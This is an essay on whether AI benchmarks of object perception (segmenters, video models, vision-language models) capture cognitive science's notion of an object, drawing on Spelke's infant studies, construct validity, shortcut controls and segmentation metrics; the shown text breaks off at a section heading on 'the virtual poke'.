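# Do AI benchmarks for object understanding measure what cognitive science means by an object?

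## What cognitive science means by an object

Object understanding is the group of capacities that let people and animals treat the world as made of separate things. A capacity here is something a mind or system can do across many situations, not just on one task. Cognitive scientists have found that adults, babies and other animals group what they see into units, expect those units to keep existing and to move in lawful ways, and see what they could do with them. AI researchers test their systems for what look like the same capacities using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Whether a good score shows an understanding of objects depends on what cognitive scientists mean by an object, and they do not entirely agree.

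A person reaching for a cup half hidden behind a cereal box has to tell where the box stops and the cup starts, although the two are neighbouring patches of colour in the image on her retina. She assumes that the cup has a part she cannot see. If her hand knocks the cup, she expects all of it to slide, including the hidden part, and she expects the box to stay put unless the cup hits it. She also sees where to grip. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke (1988), in *Where Perceiving Ends and Thinking Begins*, pointed out that the image is little help with any of this, because objects have boundaries but a visual scene is a continuous spread of surfaces, and nearer things cut the farther ones into fragments. Von Hofsten and Spelke (1985), in *Object Perception and Object-Directed Reaching in Infancy*, used reaching to measure what babies perceive as one object. They looked at which parts of a display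 babies reached for as a whole, reasoning that a baby reaches for what she takes to be one thing.

Psychological research on objects mostly concerns objecthood, meaning whatever makes an agent treat part of the world as one object, and leaves the question of what objects really are to philosophers. *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI* (Rutar, Markelius et al., 2025) sorts this research into three traditions that developed largely separately.

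### Gestalt, developmental and ecological psychology

Gestalt psychologists study perceptual grouping, the binding of parts of a scene into units. In 1923 Max Wertheimer described cues that make people see separate elements as belonging together. One is proximity, which makes six dots spaced in twos look like three pairs. Another is similarity, which makes a grid whose rows alternate between black and white look like rows rather than columns. Good continuation makes pieces that line up along a smooth path look like one line, so two crossed pencils look like two straight pencils rather than two bent ones touching at the corner. Common fate is grouping by shared motion, so a speckled bird unnoticed among speckled leaves appears as soon as its patches move together. No single cue is essential, and Rutar and colleagues note that some combinations give a stronger impression of an object than others.

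Wertheimer and his colleagues also claimed that all these cues express one tendency, *Prägnanz* or good form, by which perception settles on the simplest and most regular organisation that fits the image. On this theory, we see the cup as continuing behind the box because a whole cup is a simpler shape than a cup with a box-shaped piece missing.

Developmental psychologists ask what babies expect things to do. Spelke has gone furthest in spelling out the answer, and researchers often use the name "Spelke object" for a bounded thing that holds together and moves as a whole when pushed. Spelke (1994), in *Initial knowledge*, gives the principles as follows:

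- Cohesion: an object moves as one connected, bounded unit. It does not break up or merge with its neighbours.
- Continuity: an object traces exactly one connected path through space and time, so it cannot vanish here and turn up over there.
- Solidity, which Spelke files under continuity: two objects cannot be in the same place at once, so one cannot pass through another.
- Contact: objects affect each other's motion if and only if they touch.

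Much of the evidence comes from babies looking longer at events that break one of these rules. The rules don't include gravity or inertia, even though babies watch things fall and roll all day. Spelke's explanation is that the early rules are the ones without exceptions. Things without visible support don't always fall, but no object of everyday size ever gets from one place to another without passing through the space between.

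The principles also describe how perceivers divide a scene into objects. Spelke (1990), in *Principles of Object Perception*, stated them as rules about points on visible surfaces. Two points lie on the same object only if a path of connected surface points links them, and on different objects only if no such path does. The path breaks where there is a gap in depth or where two surfaces slide against each other. Perceivers also interpret an object as rigid if they can, and separated objects as moving independently if they can. It follows that two surfaces moving together rigidly, with no visible gap between them, count as connected. People need this inference to perceive an object as whole when its middle is hidden.

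The third tradition, ecological psychology, starts from action. James Gibson coined the noun "affordance" in 1979 for what the environment offers an animal, for good or ill. More exactly, an affordance is an action that a thing makes possible for an agent with a particular body. A full cup affords drinking to a person who can grasp and lift it. Rutar and colleagues observe that the same cup affords a spider shelter from a toad when it is empty and drowning when it is full. An affordance is therefore a relation between a thing and a body, but it does not depend on what the animal wants. An apple still affords eating to someone who has just had lunch. Gibson also suggested that animals perceive affordances directly. On his view, a person sees where a hand would go just by seeing how the cup's surfaces are laid out, without first identifying it as a cup and working out what cups are for.

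### The rod-and-box experiment

Gestalt psychologists and developmental psychologists make different predictions about a half-hidden object. Kellman and Spelke (1983) tested these predictions on four-month-olds in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*. Babies of that age can barely reach for things, so the experimenters measured how long they looked at displays. Babies look less at a display when they see it repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. When a new display appears, they look longer again, and the increase is larger the more different the display seems to them.

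The babies watched a black rod slide from side to side behind a tan block that hid its middle. Once a baby's looking time had fallen by half, the experimenters removed the block and alternately showed a complete rod and a broken rod with a gap where the block had been. The broken rod should seem new to a baby who had seen one rod passing behind the block, while the complete rod should seem new to a baby who had seen only two short pieces. For half the babies, the "rod" behind the block was actually two aligned pieces, so they could not have picked up any information about the hidden part.

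Kellman and Spelke then varied the display. They held the rod still, and they swapped it for a triangle, which has a better form in the Gestalt sense. They also replaced the rod's lower half with an irregular red polygon that differed in colour from the upper half and was not aligned with it. The table gives the average increase in looking time, in seconds, when each test object first appeared.

| What the babies had watched | Complete object | Broken object |
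|---|---|---|
| Rod moving behind a still block | 0.6 | 32.2 |
| Top of the rod moving, bottom still (baseline) | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Rod and block both still | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Triangle and block both still | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Rod and block moving together | 9.9 | 11.7 |
| Rod and mismatched polygon moving behind a still block | 5.4 | 19.6 |

Babies who had seen the rod move treated the complete rod as familiar and looked longer at the broken one. Most of this effect came from the first pair of test trials, and the preference was gone on the second pair. When nothing moved, babies showed no preference, even though the rod's ends matched and lined up and the triangle was a highly regular shape. Babies still treated the mismatched rod and polygon as one object when the two parts moved together, although the parts violated similarity and good continuation. Motion had this effect only when it distinguished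 the rod from the block.

Kellman and Spelke checked whether babies in the still conditions had simply ignored whatever was behind the block. They used rod pieces with a gap larger than the block, so that parts which had been visible were now missing. Babies looked longer at those pieces than at the complete rod, so they had noticed the visible ends and did not take the rod to stop where the block began. They just had no definite idea of how it continued. Kellman and Spelke compare them to an adult who does not think the world ends behind her head, but does not see it continuing in any particular way either.

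Adults use motion and form together, whereas the four-month-olds seemed to use only motion. Ten undergraduates rated similar displays from −4 (certainly two objects) to 4 (certainly one). They judged the still rod and the still triangle to be connected, and were surer about the triangle. Motion raised their ratings for the rod. They also judged the moving rod and polygon to be one object, but gave that display the lowest rating of any they judged to be one object.

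In a later experiment that Spelke describes, babies evidently responded to a half-hidden rod's movement in the world, not to the movement of its image. They looked at the rod while sitting in a chair that swung through an arc. When the rod stood still, its image swept across their visual field because they were moving, and they did not treat its visible ends as connected. When the rod moved with the chair, its image hardly shifted, but they did treat the ends as connected. Babies also seem to apply the same rule by touch. Four-month-olds held two rings under a cloth, one in each hand. If the rings could move only together, the babies later looked longer at a display of two separate rings, as if they had felt a single object. If the rings moved independently, they looked longer at connected rings.

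The strong conclusion, that shared motion alone determines whether young babies see a partly hidden object as one, has not held up. Johnson and colleagues (2002) report experiments in which four-month-olds saw the visible parts of a rod as separate objects, even though they moved together, because their edges would not have met if extended behind the block. Smith, Johnson and Spelke (2003) accordingly attribute the motion-only result to "some early experiments". Rutar and colleagues cite other work that found that babies of three or four months also respond to proximity. The difference between motion and other cues is therefore one of degree, though still a large one. Shared motion can lead a young baby to see a partly hidden object as one when matching colour and a simple shape leave this undecided.

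Findings on adjacent objects are similar. *Gestalt Relations and Object Perception* (Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues, 1993) concluded from earlier studies that infants do not seem to use similarity, good continuation or good form to tell where one object ends and its neighbour begins. Three-month-olds treated two touching objects of different colours, textures and shapes as a single unit until one moved relative to the other.

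### What makes something an object

Kellman and Spelke took their results as evidence against Gestalt theory. The theory says that all the Gestalt cues come from one tendency toward simplicity, so a baby who had that tendency should not follow one cue, common fate, and ignore the rest. A Gestalt psychologist could reply that babies pick up the other cues later, but the later timetable also fits the theory poorly, because it looks like piecemeal learning about particular kinds of thing. By Spelke's account, babies begin to join the parts of a still, evenly coloured, well-aligned shape between five and seven months, and begin to see mismatched parts as two things some time between seven months and two and a half years. Yet at five months they already complete a half-hidden photograph of a face, though not a face-shaped piece of nonsense.

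The Gestalt psychologists had a good argument against the idea that children learn the grouping cues, though. To learn that objects tend to have one colour and smooth edges, a child must already be able to pick out objects. If she needed those cues to pick them out, she could never start learning them. Spelke agrees that something has to come first, but proposes that it is the rules about connected, separately moving bodies. The child uses those rules to pick out her first objects, and from these objects she learns what objects usually look like. On this view, a regular shape is a useful sign of an object but not part of what makes something an object.

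The philosopher Mohan Matthen goes further. His *Objects, Seeing, and Object-Seeing* (2021) argues that marking off a region of the visual field is neither sufficient nor necessary for seeing an object. It is not sufficient because a dog in a film stands out from its background, yet viewers don't try to pat it. To look like an object, a thing has to look as if it occupies a place, has a far side, can be touched, and acts as one causally connected whole. Marking off a region is not necessary either. If a white sheet with large blue dots lies under a second white sheet with holes that exactly match the dots, the two look like one sheet. When the top sheet slides, every dot is cut off at the same moment and in the same direction, and two sheets become visible, although the outline of the lower one never comes into view. Matthen's *Material Objects as the Singular Subjects of External Perception*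 explains that perception would favour material objects because the higher animals depend on interacting with them for food, reproduction and social life.

Other theorists hold that the perceiver supplies the organisation that makes something an object. Feldman (2003), in *What is a visual object?*, compares an object to a fist, which exists only when five fingers are arranged in a certain way, except that an object's arrangement comes from the perceiver. A definition should then describe how our perceptual interpretations are organised, not how the world is. The philosopher E. J. Green has a related view. As Matthen reports it, Green treats a perceptual object as a collection of parts with regular relations among them, such that adding or removing a part would make the whole less regular. Such grouping lets the visual system compress large amounts of data, and material bodies are just the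 most common things it picks out. Green (2018), in *What do object files pick out?*, applies the idea to object files, the records vision uses to keep track of things. He argues that the evidence usually offered for a system tuned to three-dimensional, cohesive, bounded bodies fits equally well with one that follows ordinary grouping cues, and that further evidence favours the grouping cues.

Rutar and colleagues consider Matthen's position extreme and suggest that the theories explain different things. On their view, grouping cues account for the early stages of building up a scene, and principles of behaviour account for cases where motion is crucial. This division is sensible and probably right about much of vision, but it does not remove the whole disagreement, because the theories still classify some things differently.

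### Hard cases

A heap of sand on a table has one colour, one texture and a closed outline, so by the static Gestalt cues it is a single unit. But it fails cohesion, because when someone pushes it from one side, some grains slide away and the rest stay put. Spelke says that we do not count the dust floating about a room as one material body, and the same reasoning applies to the sand. The heap is a harder case, though, because it is connected until somebody touches it, so a photograph cannot show that it lacks cohesion. Its affordances also differ from a cup's, since a person can scoop a heap or dig in it but cannot pick it up by one edge.

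Shadows have clear outlines and often move as units, which is enough for grouping, but they break the principles of object behaviour. According to Van de Walle, Rubenstein and Spelke (1998), shadows violate cohesion because two shadows blend when they meet, and one shadow splits when it passes from one surface onto another. They also violate contact, because a shadow moves with the lamp and with the thing that casts it, even though it never touches the lamp and often lies some way from the thing. Adults act on the difference between shadows and objects without thinking. In Matthen's example, a driver brakes for a car that pulls out in front of him but drives straight on through the shadow of a cloud.

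Green and Matthen disagree about whether a flock of geese counts as a perceptual object. Green points out that we see a flock as a unit although it does not cohere, and concludes that cohesion cannot be what perceptual objects have in common. Matthen agrees that the flock is a unit but denies that it looks like an object. Nobody would be surprised to see a crow fly through the middle of a flock, or to see the flock divide in two, so Matthen seems to describe people's expectations better. This does not refute Green if he only wants to explain which things vision can select and follow. Much of the disagreement is about whether "object" should mean those things or the things people expect to be solid and stay together.

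Unlike a shadow, a camouflaged moth is cohesive and solid, but static cues group its wings with the bark. It becomes visible when it flutters, because its parts move together and the bark does not. A theory that starts from lawful behaviour can easily count the moth as an object even while it is hidden. A theory based only on colour, texture and outline would imply that there was no object on the trunk until the wings moved, when in fact the observer just couldn't see it.

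Spelke's principles wrongly group a horse and rider as one object, because the two touch and move together. Spelke concedes this and says that some further process has to find the boundary, such as recognising horses and people as kinds of thing. The principles also fail to unify the visible parts of any stationary object whose middle is hidden, such as a cup behind something narrower. An adult fills in the missing part effortlessly, so she must be using more than the principles that guided the four-month-olds, whether that is the Gestalt cues, her knowledge of cups, or both.

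### The AI systems that researchers test

When *What is a perceptual object?* (Peters and Kriegeskorte, 2019) compared machine vision with human vision, the usual systems were image-recognition networks. These labelled objects about as well as people do but stayed largely tied to the current image. Researchers now run object tests on a wider range of systems. Segmenters assign each pixel of an image or video to a region, which is the usual AI counterpart of perceptual grouping. Latent video predictors, chiefly Meta's V-JEPA, learn by predicting a representation of hidden parts of a video rather than their pixels. Video generators produce pixels. Vision-language models take images or video along with text and answer in text. Agents in simulated worlds can move around, push objects and look behind them.

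## When a test score is evidence of a capacity

Researchers take an AI system's high test score as a sign of a capacity such as object permanence, which means representing an object as still existing somewhere while it is out of sight. Nobody can observe such a capacity directly, and psychologists have the same difficulty with a personality trait or a baby's belief about a hidden toy. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the capacity its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes several aspects of construct validity, four of which matter most for tests about objects.

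A test has content validity if it covers the different parts of the capacity it is meant to measure. A test of Spelke's principles that showed only solid things colliding would leave out cohesion, so a system could get full marks while predicting that a cup will crumble when someone pushes it. Predictive validity means that scores predict performance outside the test. An affordance test has it if a robot that scores well is also likely to pick up an unfamiliar mug without dropping it.

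A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same capacity. If a video model's prediction error jumps when a ball fails to come out from behind a screen, and the same model can answer a question about where the ball is, each result supports the other. A test has discriminant validity if its results don't simply follow those of tests for something else. *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* reports that the physical understanding of video generators such as Sora and Runway was unrelated to how realistic their videos looked. Visual realism was therefore not a valid measure of how well those generators, which are now old, understood physics.

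### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish competence (having a capacity) from performance (what someone does on a particular task). Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied this distinction to machines. When a machine fails in a way no person would, the failure may reflect a deep difference in capacity or only something superficial about the task.

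Jean Piaget observed that babies younger than about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and argued that they don't understand that hidden things still exist. Many later psychologists think that these babies do understand, but forget the toy or can't coordinate the movements needed to get it. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell compares this with a 2024 finding by Hu and Frank that some small language models assigned higher probabilities to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones, but did badly when asked to judge each sentence.

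An animal or a model can also pass a test without having the capacity it is meant to measure. Mitchell's example is Clever Hans, a German horse who tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. A study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed if the questioner did not know the answer, or if Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading people's expressions to know when to stop tapping. Osmanli, Cheng and Gong (2026) point out in *Grounding Video Reasoning in Physical Signals* that a video model can similarly answer a question about pouring or collision from regularities in text and still be unable to identify where or when the event happens in the video.

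Mitchell's group found both kinds of error with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles about basic concepts such as inside and outside. The solver sees a few coloured grids before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The group gave the puzzles to OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models, with numbers standing for the colours, and asked the models to state the rule as well. When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. On one puzzle, o3's rule ignored objects and was wrong, but happened to produce the right grid. When the models got pictures instead of numbers, they sometimes stated the right rule but gave a wrong answer because they misjudged the size of the grid.

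An unintended rule is not a failure just because people would not use it. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that feedback mechanisms might not be necessary for some visual reasoning tasks, although earlier researchers had suggested they were. A machine could likewise keep track of hidden objects by a method no animal uses. The rules in Mitchell's study are a problem because many of them depended on the colour codes or other details of the puzzles, so there was little reason to expect them to work elsewhere.

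### What reviews of benchmarks have found

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks, nearly all from conference papers published between 2018 and 2024. Of the papers, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was supposed to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and Bean and colleagues counted even an author's suggestion that the design better captured what users want as evidence. Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These percentages are rough because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. Still, they suggest that benchmarks are often named for abilities they haven't been shown to measure.

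In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and gave each benchmark a label, such as "reasoning" or "knowledge", based mainly on what its makers said it measured. They dropped eight benchmarks that ranked the models unreliably. For each pair of the remaining 48, they calculated a Spearman correlation, which is 1 if both benchmarks rank the models in the same order and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. If the labels are right, two reasoning benchmarks should correlate more strongly with each other than with a knowledge benchmark.

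For capabilities, benchmarks' rankings of AI models agreed about as strongly across different concepts as within one, except for summarisation. Desai and colleagues then looked at individual questions. They fitted a statistical model that gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty, and checked whether it predicted answers better with one shared ability for two benchmarks or with a separate ability for each. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, separate abilities for knowledge and reasoning improved the prediction by only 0.011. The method can separate two things when they really differ, since the improvement was 0.062 for pairs in which one benchmark tested whether models refuse harmful requests and the other whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones.

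Scoring format also mattered. The formats were multiple choice, exact matching of a written answer, and grading by another language model. When Desai and colleagues included format and concept in the same regression, sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (0.275 versus 0.138).

The agreement across concepts might mean only that some models are better at everything, since Desai and colleagues did not remove general ability from their correlations. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found, in other data, that the dominant factor behind language models' scores appeared to be a stand-in for model size. Knowledge and reasoning may still be different capacities, but these scores are weak evidence that the benchmarks measure them separately.

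It is unclear how far this applies to tests of vision. All 56 benchmarks consist of text. Bean and colleagues included benchmarks with images but excluded those that needed video. Similar problems probably affect vision-language models, which also answer in text and vary greatly in size. This is less clear for segmenters and latent video predictors, because many of their tests do not involve answering questions.

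*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) is the closest visual counterpart. Li and colleagues tested 230 vision-language models on CoreCognition, a benchmark of 1,503 questions with images or videos that covers 12 abilities. Scores on permanence, continuity and spatial understanding correlated only weakly with scores on most of the abilities that children develop later. This looks better for discriminant validity than the text results do. However, noise in the tests could also produce weak correlations, and Li and colleagues had only one set of questions for each ability, so they could not check whether different tests of permanence agree. Scores on most of the abilities predicted the same models' results on 26 public benchmarks well, but scores on intuitive physics did not.

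### Shortcuts and how to control for them

A shortcut is a way to score well on a test without the capacity the test is meant to measure. Psychologists look for shortcuts in their own experiments, and Mitchell describes an example. In a 2007 study, babies watched a puppet struggle up a hill while a second puppet helped it and a third pushed it down, and they preferred the helper. Five years later, another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top, but only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bouncing to the other scenes, the babies preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down. The first team disputed this, but in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks AI researchers rarely check for shortcuts in this way. She gives six principles for evaluation, and the most important, she thinks, is to design control experiments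 that rule out other explanations. The others are to beware of seeing human traits in machines, to vary the test items, to investigate how a system gets its answers, to distinguish performance from competence, and to study errors and value negative results.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Index*, ran controls of this kind on 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks. They gave models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, only part of the information in each item and increased the amount in five steps. They counted a benchmark as broken at the first step where a model came within five percentage points of the score Gemini 3.5 Flash got when it was given frames from the whole video in order.

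| What the model had to go on | Benchmarks that broke at this step |
|---|---|
| Answer options only | 17 |
| Options and question | 13 |
| Other items from the same benchmark | 5 |
| One frame, or written captions | 27 |
| Shuffled frames, or a tenth of the video | 15 |
| (never broke) | 38 |

So 35 of the 115 benchmarks failed the check in which models see no frames. The failure rate was 34% for benchmarks from 2025 and 2026, compared with 19% for older ones. Song and colleagues suspect that language models, which now help to write many of the questions, leave clues in the wording. On the 51 benchmarks where they shuffled the frames, models typically kept 96% of their score. A permanence test with that result would be worthless, because whether an object followed one continuous path depends on the order of events.

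A break doesn't always prove there is a shortcut. If Gemini scored close to chance with the full video, a model that was guessing could come within five points of it. Captions also carry real information about what happened. A more direct measure is *s* − *c* − *ε*, the part of a score that neither chance nor the best shortcut explains, where *s* is the model's score, *c* is chance, and *ε* is how far the best shortcut beats chance. If a model scores 70% on a four-option test and another model gets 60% without the video, only 10 points are left, and even those might come from a shortcut that nobody has tried.

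Some of frontier models' performance remains after such filtering. On 840 of the hardest questions that remained after Song and colleagues' controls, Claude Opus 5 beat every open-source model by more than 37 percentage points. Song and colleagues also found that benchmarks can appear to have convergent validity because they overlap. PAI-Bench-U and PhysicalAI gave nearly identical scores, but they share 191 questions.

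Researchers can build a test in which common shortcuts don't work, instead of looking for shortcuts afterwards. *A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) does this with 55,000 questions about physical events. Each question comes with two very similar videos with opposite correct answers, and a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both. A model that relies on the wording will give the same answer twice, so it would be right on half the videos but score zero on the pairs. Random guessing would score 25%. People scored 92.9% and the best open-source model scored 40.2%. A model would get about 40% if it knew the answers to a fifth of the pairs and guessed the rest. The model score is from 2025 and is weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would do, but the scoring method is just as useful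 for them.

Pairing rules out any shortcut that relies on what the two videos share, but not a cue that changes along with the answer, such as a flicker where an editor has deleted an object. *TimeBlind* (2026) narrows the possible differences by using pairs that look nearly the same frame by frame and differ only in timing. Pairing also fails if a model learned the answers in training, so Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* keeps the answers to the held-out questions private for two other video tests, IntPhys 2 and CausalVQA.

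Li and colleagues used a related control, which they call concept hacking. They altered what 45 CoreCognition items showed so that the same question had the opposite answer. One original scene shows a bridge that seems to narrow with distance, though its width is constant. The altered version would need a bridge that actually narrows. A model that has learned to answer that distant things only look smaller will get only the original right, while one that judges width by how it looks in the picture will get only the altered version right. To get both right reliably, a model has to distinguish perspective from real narrowing.

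Li and colleagues found many models of both lopsided kinds. GPT-4o, for example, did well on the original items but worse than chance on the altered ones. Most models beat chance on both sets, but unlike people, almost none did equally well on both. Larger models were not reliably better. The design is more valuable than the particular results, because the models date from 2024 and early 2025 and 45 pairs is a small sample.

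They are also too quick to treat any mistake on an original item as a sign that the model lacks the underlying knowledge. When they added a short description of the concept to the prompt, accuracy across the whole benchmark rose by more than 6%, so some of the models evidently had knowledge that their first answers didn't show. The headline scores, such as GPT-4o's 53% on permanence against 88% for people, may therefore also understate the models' knowledge.

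### What a probe can show

Many tests of video models examine the model's internal representations instead of its answers. Researchers freeze the model, show it videos, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read some fact from those representations, such as whether an event is physically possible. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) explains why this can be preferable. A video model can answer questions only if it is connected to a language model and the two are trained together, and the score would then partly reflect that extra training. The researchers therefore turned Krojer and colleagues' questions into a judgement of whether each video is physically plausible, and trained probes to make it.

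A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form that a simple classifier can extract. Probing avoids some performance problems, because the model does not have to interpret a question or produce words. But the probe learned from labelled examples which differences to look for, and the model may never use those differences. For example, a probe might find the position of a hidden ball in a model that makes predictions as if the ball were gone.

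To show that a model uses information about the ball's position, researchers have to connect that information to the model's behaviour. They could alter the part of the representation that encodes the position and see whether the model's prediction of where the ball will reappear changes accordingly. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be encoded in a form too complicated for a simple classifier to detect.

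### Conditions for a test of an object capacity

The first three conditions below are the minimum for treating a score as evidence of a capacity. A benchmark that also meets the last two supports a much stronger claim.

1. The makers define the capacity, and the items cover it. Li and colleagues define continuity as objects persisting as "unified, cohesive entities across space and time", which combines two of Spelke's principles. A low score on such items could mean that a model expects objects to break up or that it expects them to jump from place to place.
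2. Shortcuts do not work. Models should score near chance without the evidence that the capacity requires, whether that is the video, the order of its frames or the one detail that differs between paired items. The answers should not be in the training data.
3. Failure means something. Researchers should check separately that the system can see the objects, understand the question and answer in the right format. People should also do well on the same items. When Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave people nine text benchmarks, mostly about social and moral judgement, their answers matched the official ones only 69.7% of the time on average. Questions about objects should be less open to dispute, yet people scored only 79% on Li and colleagues' continuity items.
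4. Scores agree with those from other tests of the same capacity in a different format, and agree less with tests of other capacities in the same format. Researchers should allow for general ability before making this comparison, and the tests should not share items.
5. The score predicts what the system does with new objects in new situations. For a probe, this includes evidence that the system's own behaviour depends on the information that the probe found.

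## Segmentation: regions in an image and objects in the world

Benchmarks for perceptual grouping usually score how closely a segmenter's regions match outlines that people drew or approved. The score depends on what those people counted as one thing, which varies a good deal between datasets.

### Four meanings of "segment"

A segment can be any patch of an image that differs from its surroundings in colour or texture. In COCO and ADE20K, two widely used image collections, a segment is a region that annotators have labelled with a category such as "car" or "tree". For someone editing a photo, it is whatever they point at. Meta's Segment Anything models (SAM) work this way, returning a region around the point where the user clicks. For a developmental psychologist, the natural unit would be a Spelke object, which holds together and moves as a whole.

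All four meanings give the same answer for a ball on a lawn, but they disagree about other ordinary things.

| | Visually distinct region | Labelled category | What the user points at | What moves as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo on a bottle | The logo | The bottle | Logo or bottle | The bottle |
| Shadow of the bottle | The shadow | Usually nothing | The shadow | Nothing |
| Plate with food and a napkin on it | Each patch of colour | Whichever items have a category | Any item, or all of them | Depends on the push |
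| Hand | Skin, up to the sleeve | The person | Hand, arm or person | Hand or person |

Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2025) found in *Discovering and using Spelke segments* that SAM often outlines logos and shadows separately, even though a logo on a bottle, for example, can't move without the bottle. This is not a mistake if SAM is meant to find any region that a user might want.

The plate is a harder case, which Venkatesh and colleagues illustrate with a household robot clearing a table. The robot has to predict that the plate and its contents will move together, and treat a napkin lying on the plate as a separate thing. But if the robot pushes the plate, the napkin moves with it, just as the food does, and if it pulls the napkin, the plate stays where it is. So which things move together depends on what the robot pushes or pulls. If Spelke's cohesion principle covers every way of moving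 a thing, it gives a clearer answer. The napkin and the plate are two objects because they can be separated without breaking either.

A hand can wave while the rest of the body stays still, but it moves with the body when the person walks. Under the cohesion principle, the person is one object with a movable part. A benchmark that allows only one correct outline can accept the hand or the whole person, but not both.

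### Overlap and the adjusted Rand index

The most common segmentation score is intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels that lie in both the predicted region and the correct one, divided by the number that lie in either. Suppose a bottle takes up 1,000 pixels, 100 of which are its logo. If the annotators outlined the whole bottle and the segmenter returns only the logo, the IoU is 100/1,000, or 0.1. If the segmenter returns the bottle plus a 300-pixel shadow, the IoU is 1,000/1,300, or about 0.77. If the annotators had outlined only the logo, a segmenter that returned the logo would have scored 1.

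Benchmarks usually report the mean IoU over all objects. Some also report average recall, the share of objects that the segmenter finds, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99. An object counts as found if its IoU passes the threshold.

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) compares two ways of dividing up a whole image, based on which pairs of pixels share a region. Let *A* be the number of pairs that the answer key puts together, *B* the number that the segmenter puts together, *S* the number that both put together, and *N* the number of all possible pairs. Then

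ARI = (*S* − *E*) / (*M* − *E*), where *E* = *AB*/*N* and *M* = (*A* + *B*)/2.

*E* is the value of *S* expected by chance for regions of those sizes. The index is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random groupings.

For example, an image might have 12 pixels, with 3 on a cup, 3 on a spoon and 6 on the table behind them. The answer key groups together 3 + 3 + 15 = 21 of the 66 pairs of pixels. If the segmenter finds the cup and spoon exactly but splits the table into six one-pixel regions, it groups together only 6 pairs. All 6 are also together in the key, so *S* is 6. *E* is 21 × 6/66, or about 1.9, and *M* is 13.5. The ARI is therefore about 4.1/11.6, or 0.35.

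Researchers often report a foreground ARI, which excludes every pixel labeled as background in the answer key. In the example, this leaves the six pixels of the cup and spoon, which the segmenter grouped perfectly, so the foreground ARI is 1. It would still be 1 if the segmenter had merged the cup with the entire table but kept the spoon separate, even though the IoU for the cup would then be only 3/9. The foreground ARI therefore measures how well a system separates objects from one another, but not how well it separates them from the background, because the answer key is used to remove the background before scoring.

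Foreground ARI is a standard score for object-centric models, which learn to describe a scene without being given object outlines. They use a small set of vectors called slots, ideally one for each object. *Dual-State Slot Attention* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated three bad answers to show how the usual scores can mislead, and compared them with the output of its own model.

| Answer | Foreground ARI | Full ARI | Mean IoU |
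|---|---|---|---|
| Foreground captured well, background in many pieces | 0.958 | 0.310 | 0.770 |
| Background handled well, foreground in many pieces | 0.455 | 0.939 | 0.381 |
| Whole image as one region | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.147 |
| Real model's output | 0.718 | 0.916 | 0.591 |

The answer with the fragmented background scores higher than the real model on foreground ARI and mean IoU, although a system that segmented scenes this way would treat a wall as many separate things. However, some of the figures don't fit the standard formula for ARI. By that formula, one region covering the whole image has a full ARI of 0, not 0.857, and its foreground ARI is 1 only if there is a single foreground object. Tran and colleagues may have calculated the index differently, so their values are only a rough guide, but the cup and spoon example shows that the weakness is real.

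Trained models can also do well on one score and badly on another. When Tran and colleagues removed one of their model's training objectives, the model's full ARI on a set of synthetic videos rose from 68.6 to 74.4 out of 100, but its foreground ARI fell from 67.6 to 43.9 and its mean IoU from 26.5 to 16.7.

### How SpelkeBench defines an object

Venkatesh and colleagues made a benchmark called SpelkeBench to test whether segmenters find things that move as a whole. Most of the images come from EntitySeg, a collection of internet photographs in which annotators had outlined objects and background areas in detail. Venkatesh and colleagues removed the regions that EntitySeg classes as "stuff", such as sky, ground and terrain, and then removed by hand things that don't normally move, such as kitchen sinks and traffic signs. They then chose 500 images with only suitable segments and a wide variety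 of objects and layouts. They also drew their own outlines on 50 images from a robotics dataset. They give the total as 500 images, although the two parts add up to 550.

The labels record what people looking at a photograph thought would move, and nobody pushed the objects to check. Venkatesh and colleagues acknowledge that labelling by Spelke's principles takes careful judgement and possibly physical interaction, which they consider too expensive at the scale needed for training. The labellers are probably right about most cups and chairs, but they can't tell from a photograph whether a vase is glued to its shelf or two stacked boxes are taped together. A system that made the same wrong assumptions as the labellers would still get full marks on these items.

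The filtering also makes the benchmark easier to interpret by leaving out hard cases. It excludes traffic signs because they are fixed to the ground, and it would probably exclude a heap of sand as part of the terrain. The theories of objecthood disagree most about things like the heap, so a high score on SpelkeBench does little to show which theory a system's behaviour fits.

### The virtual poke

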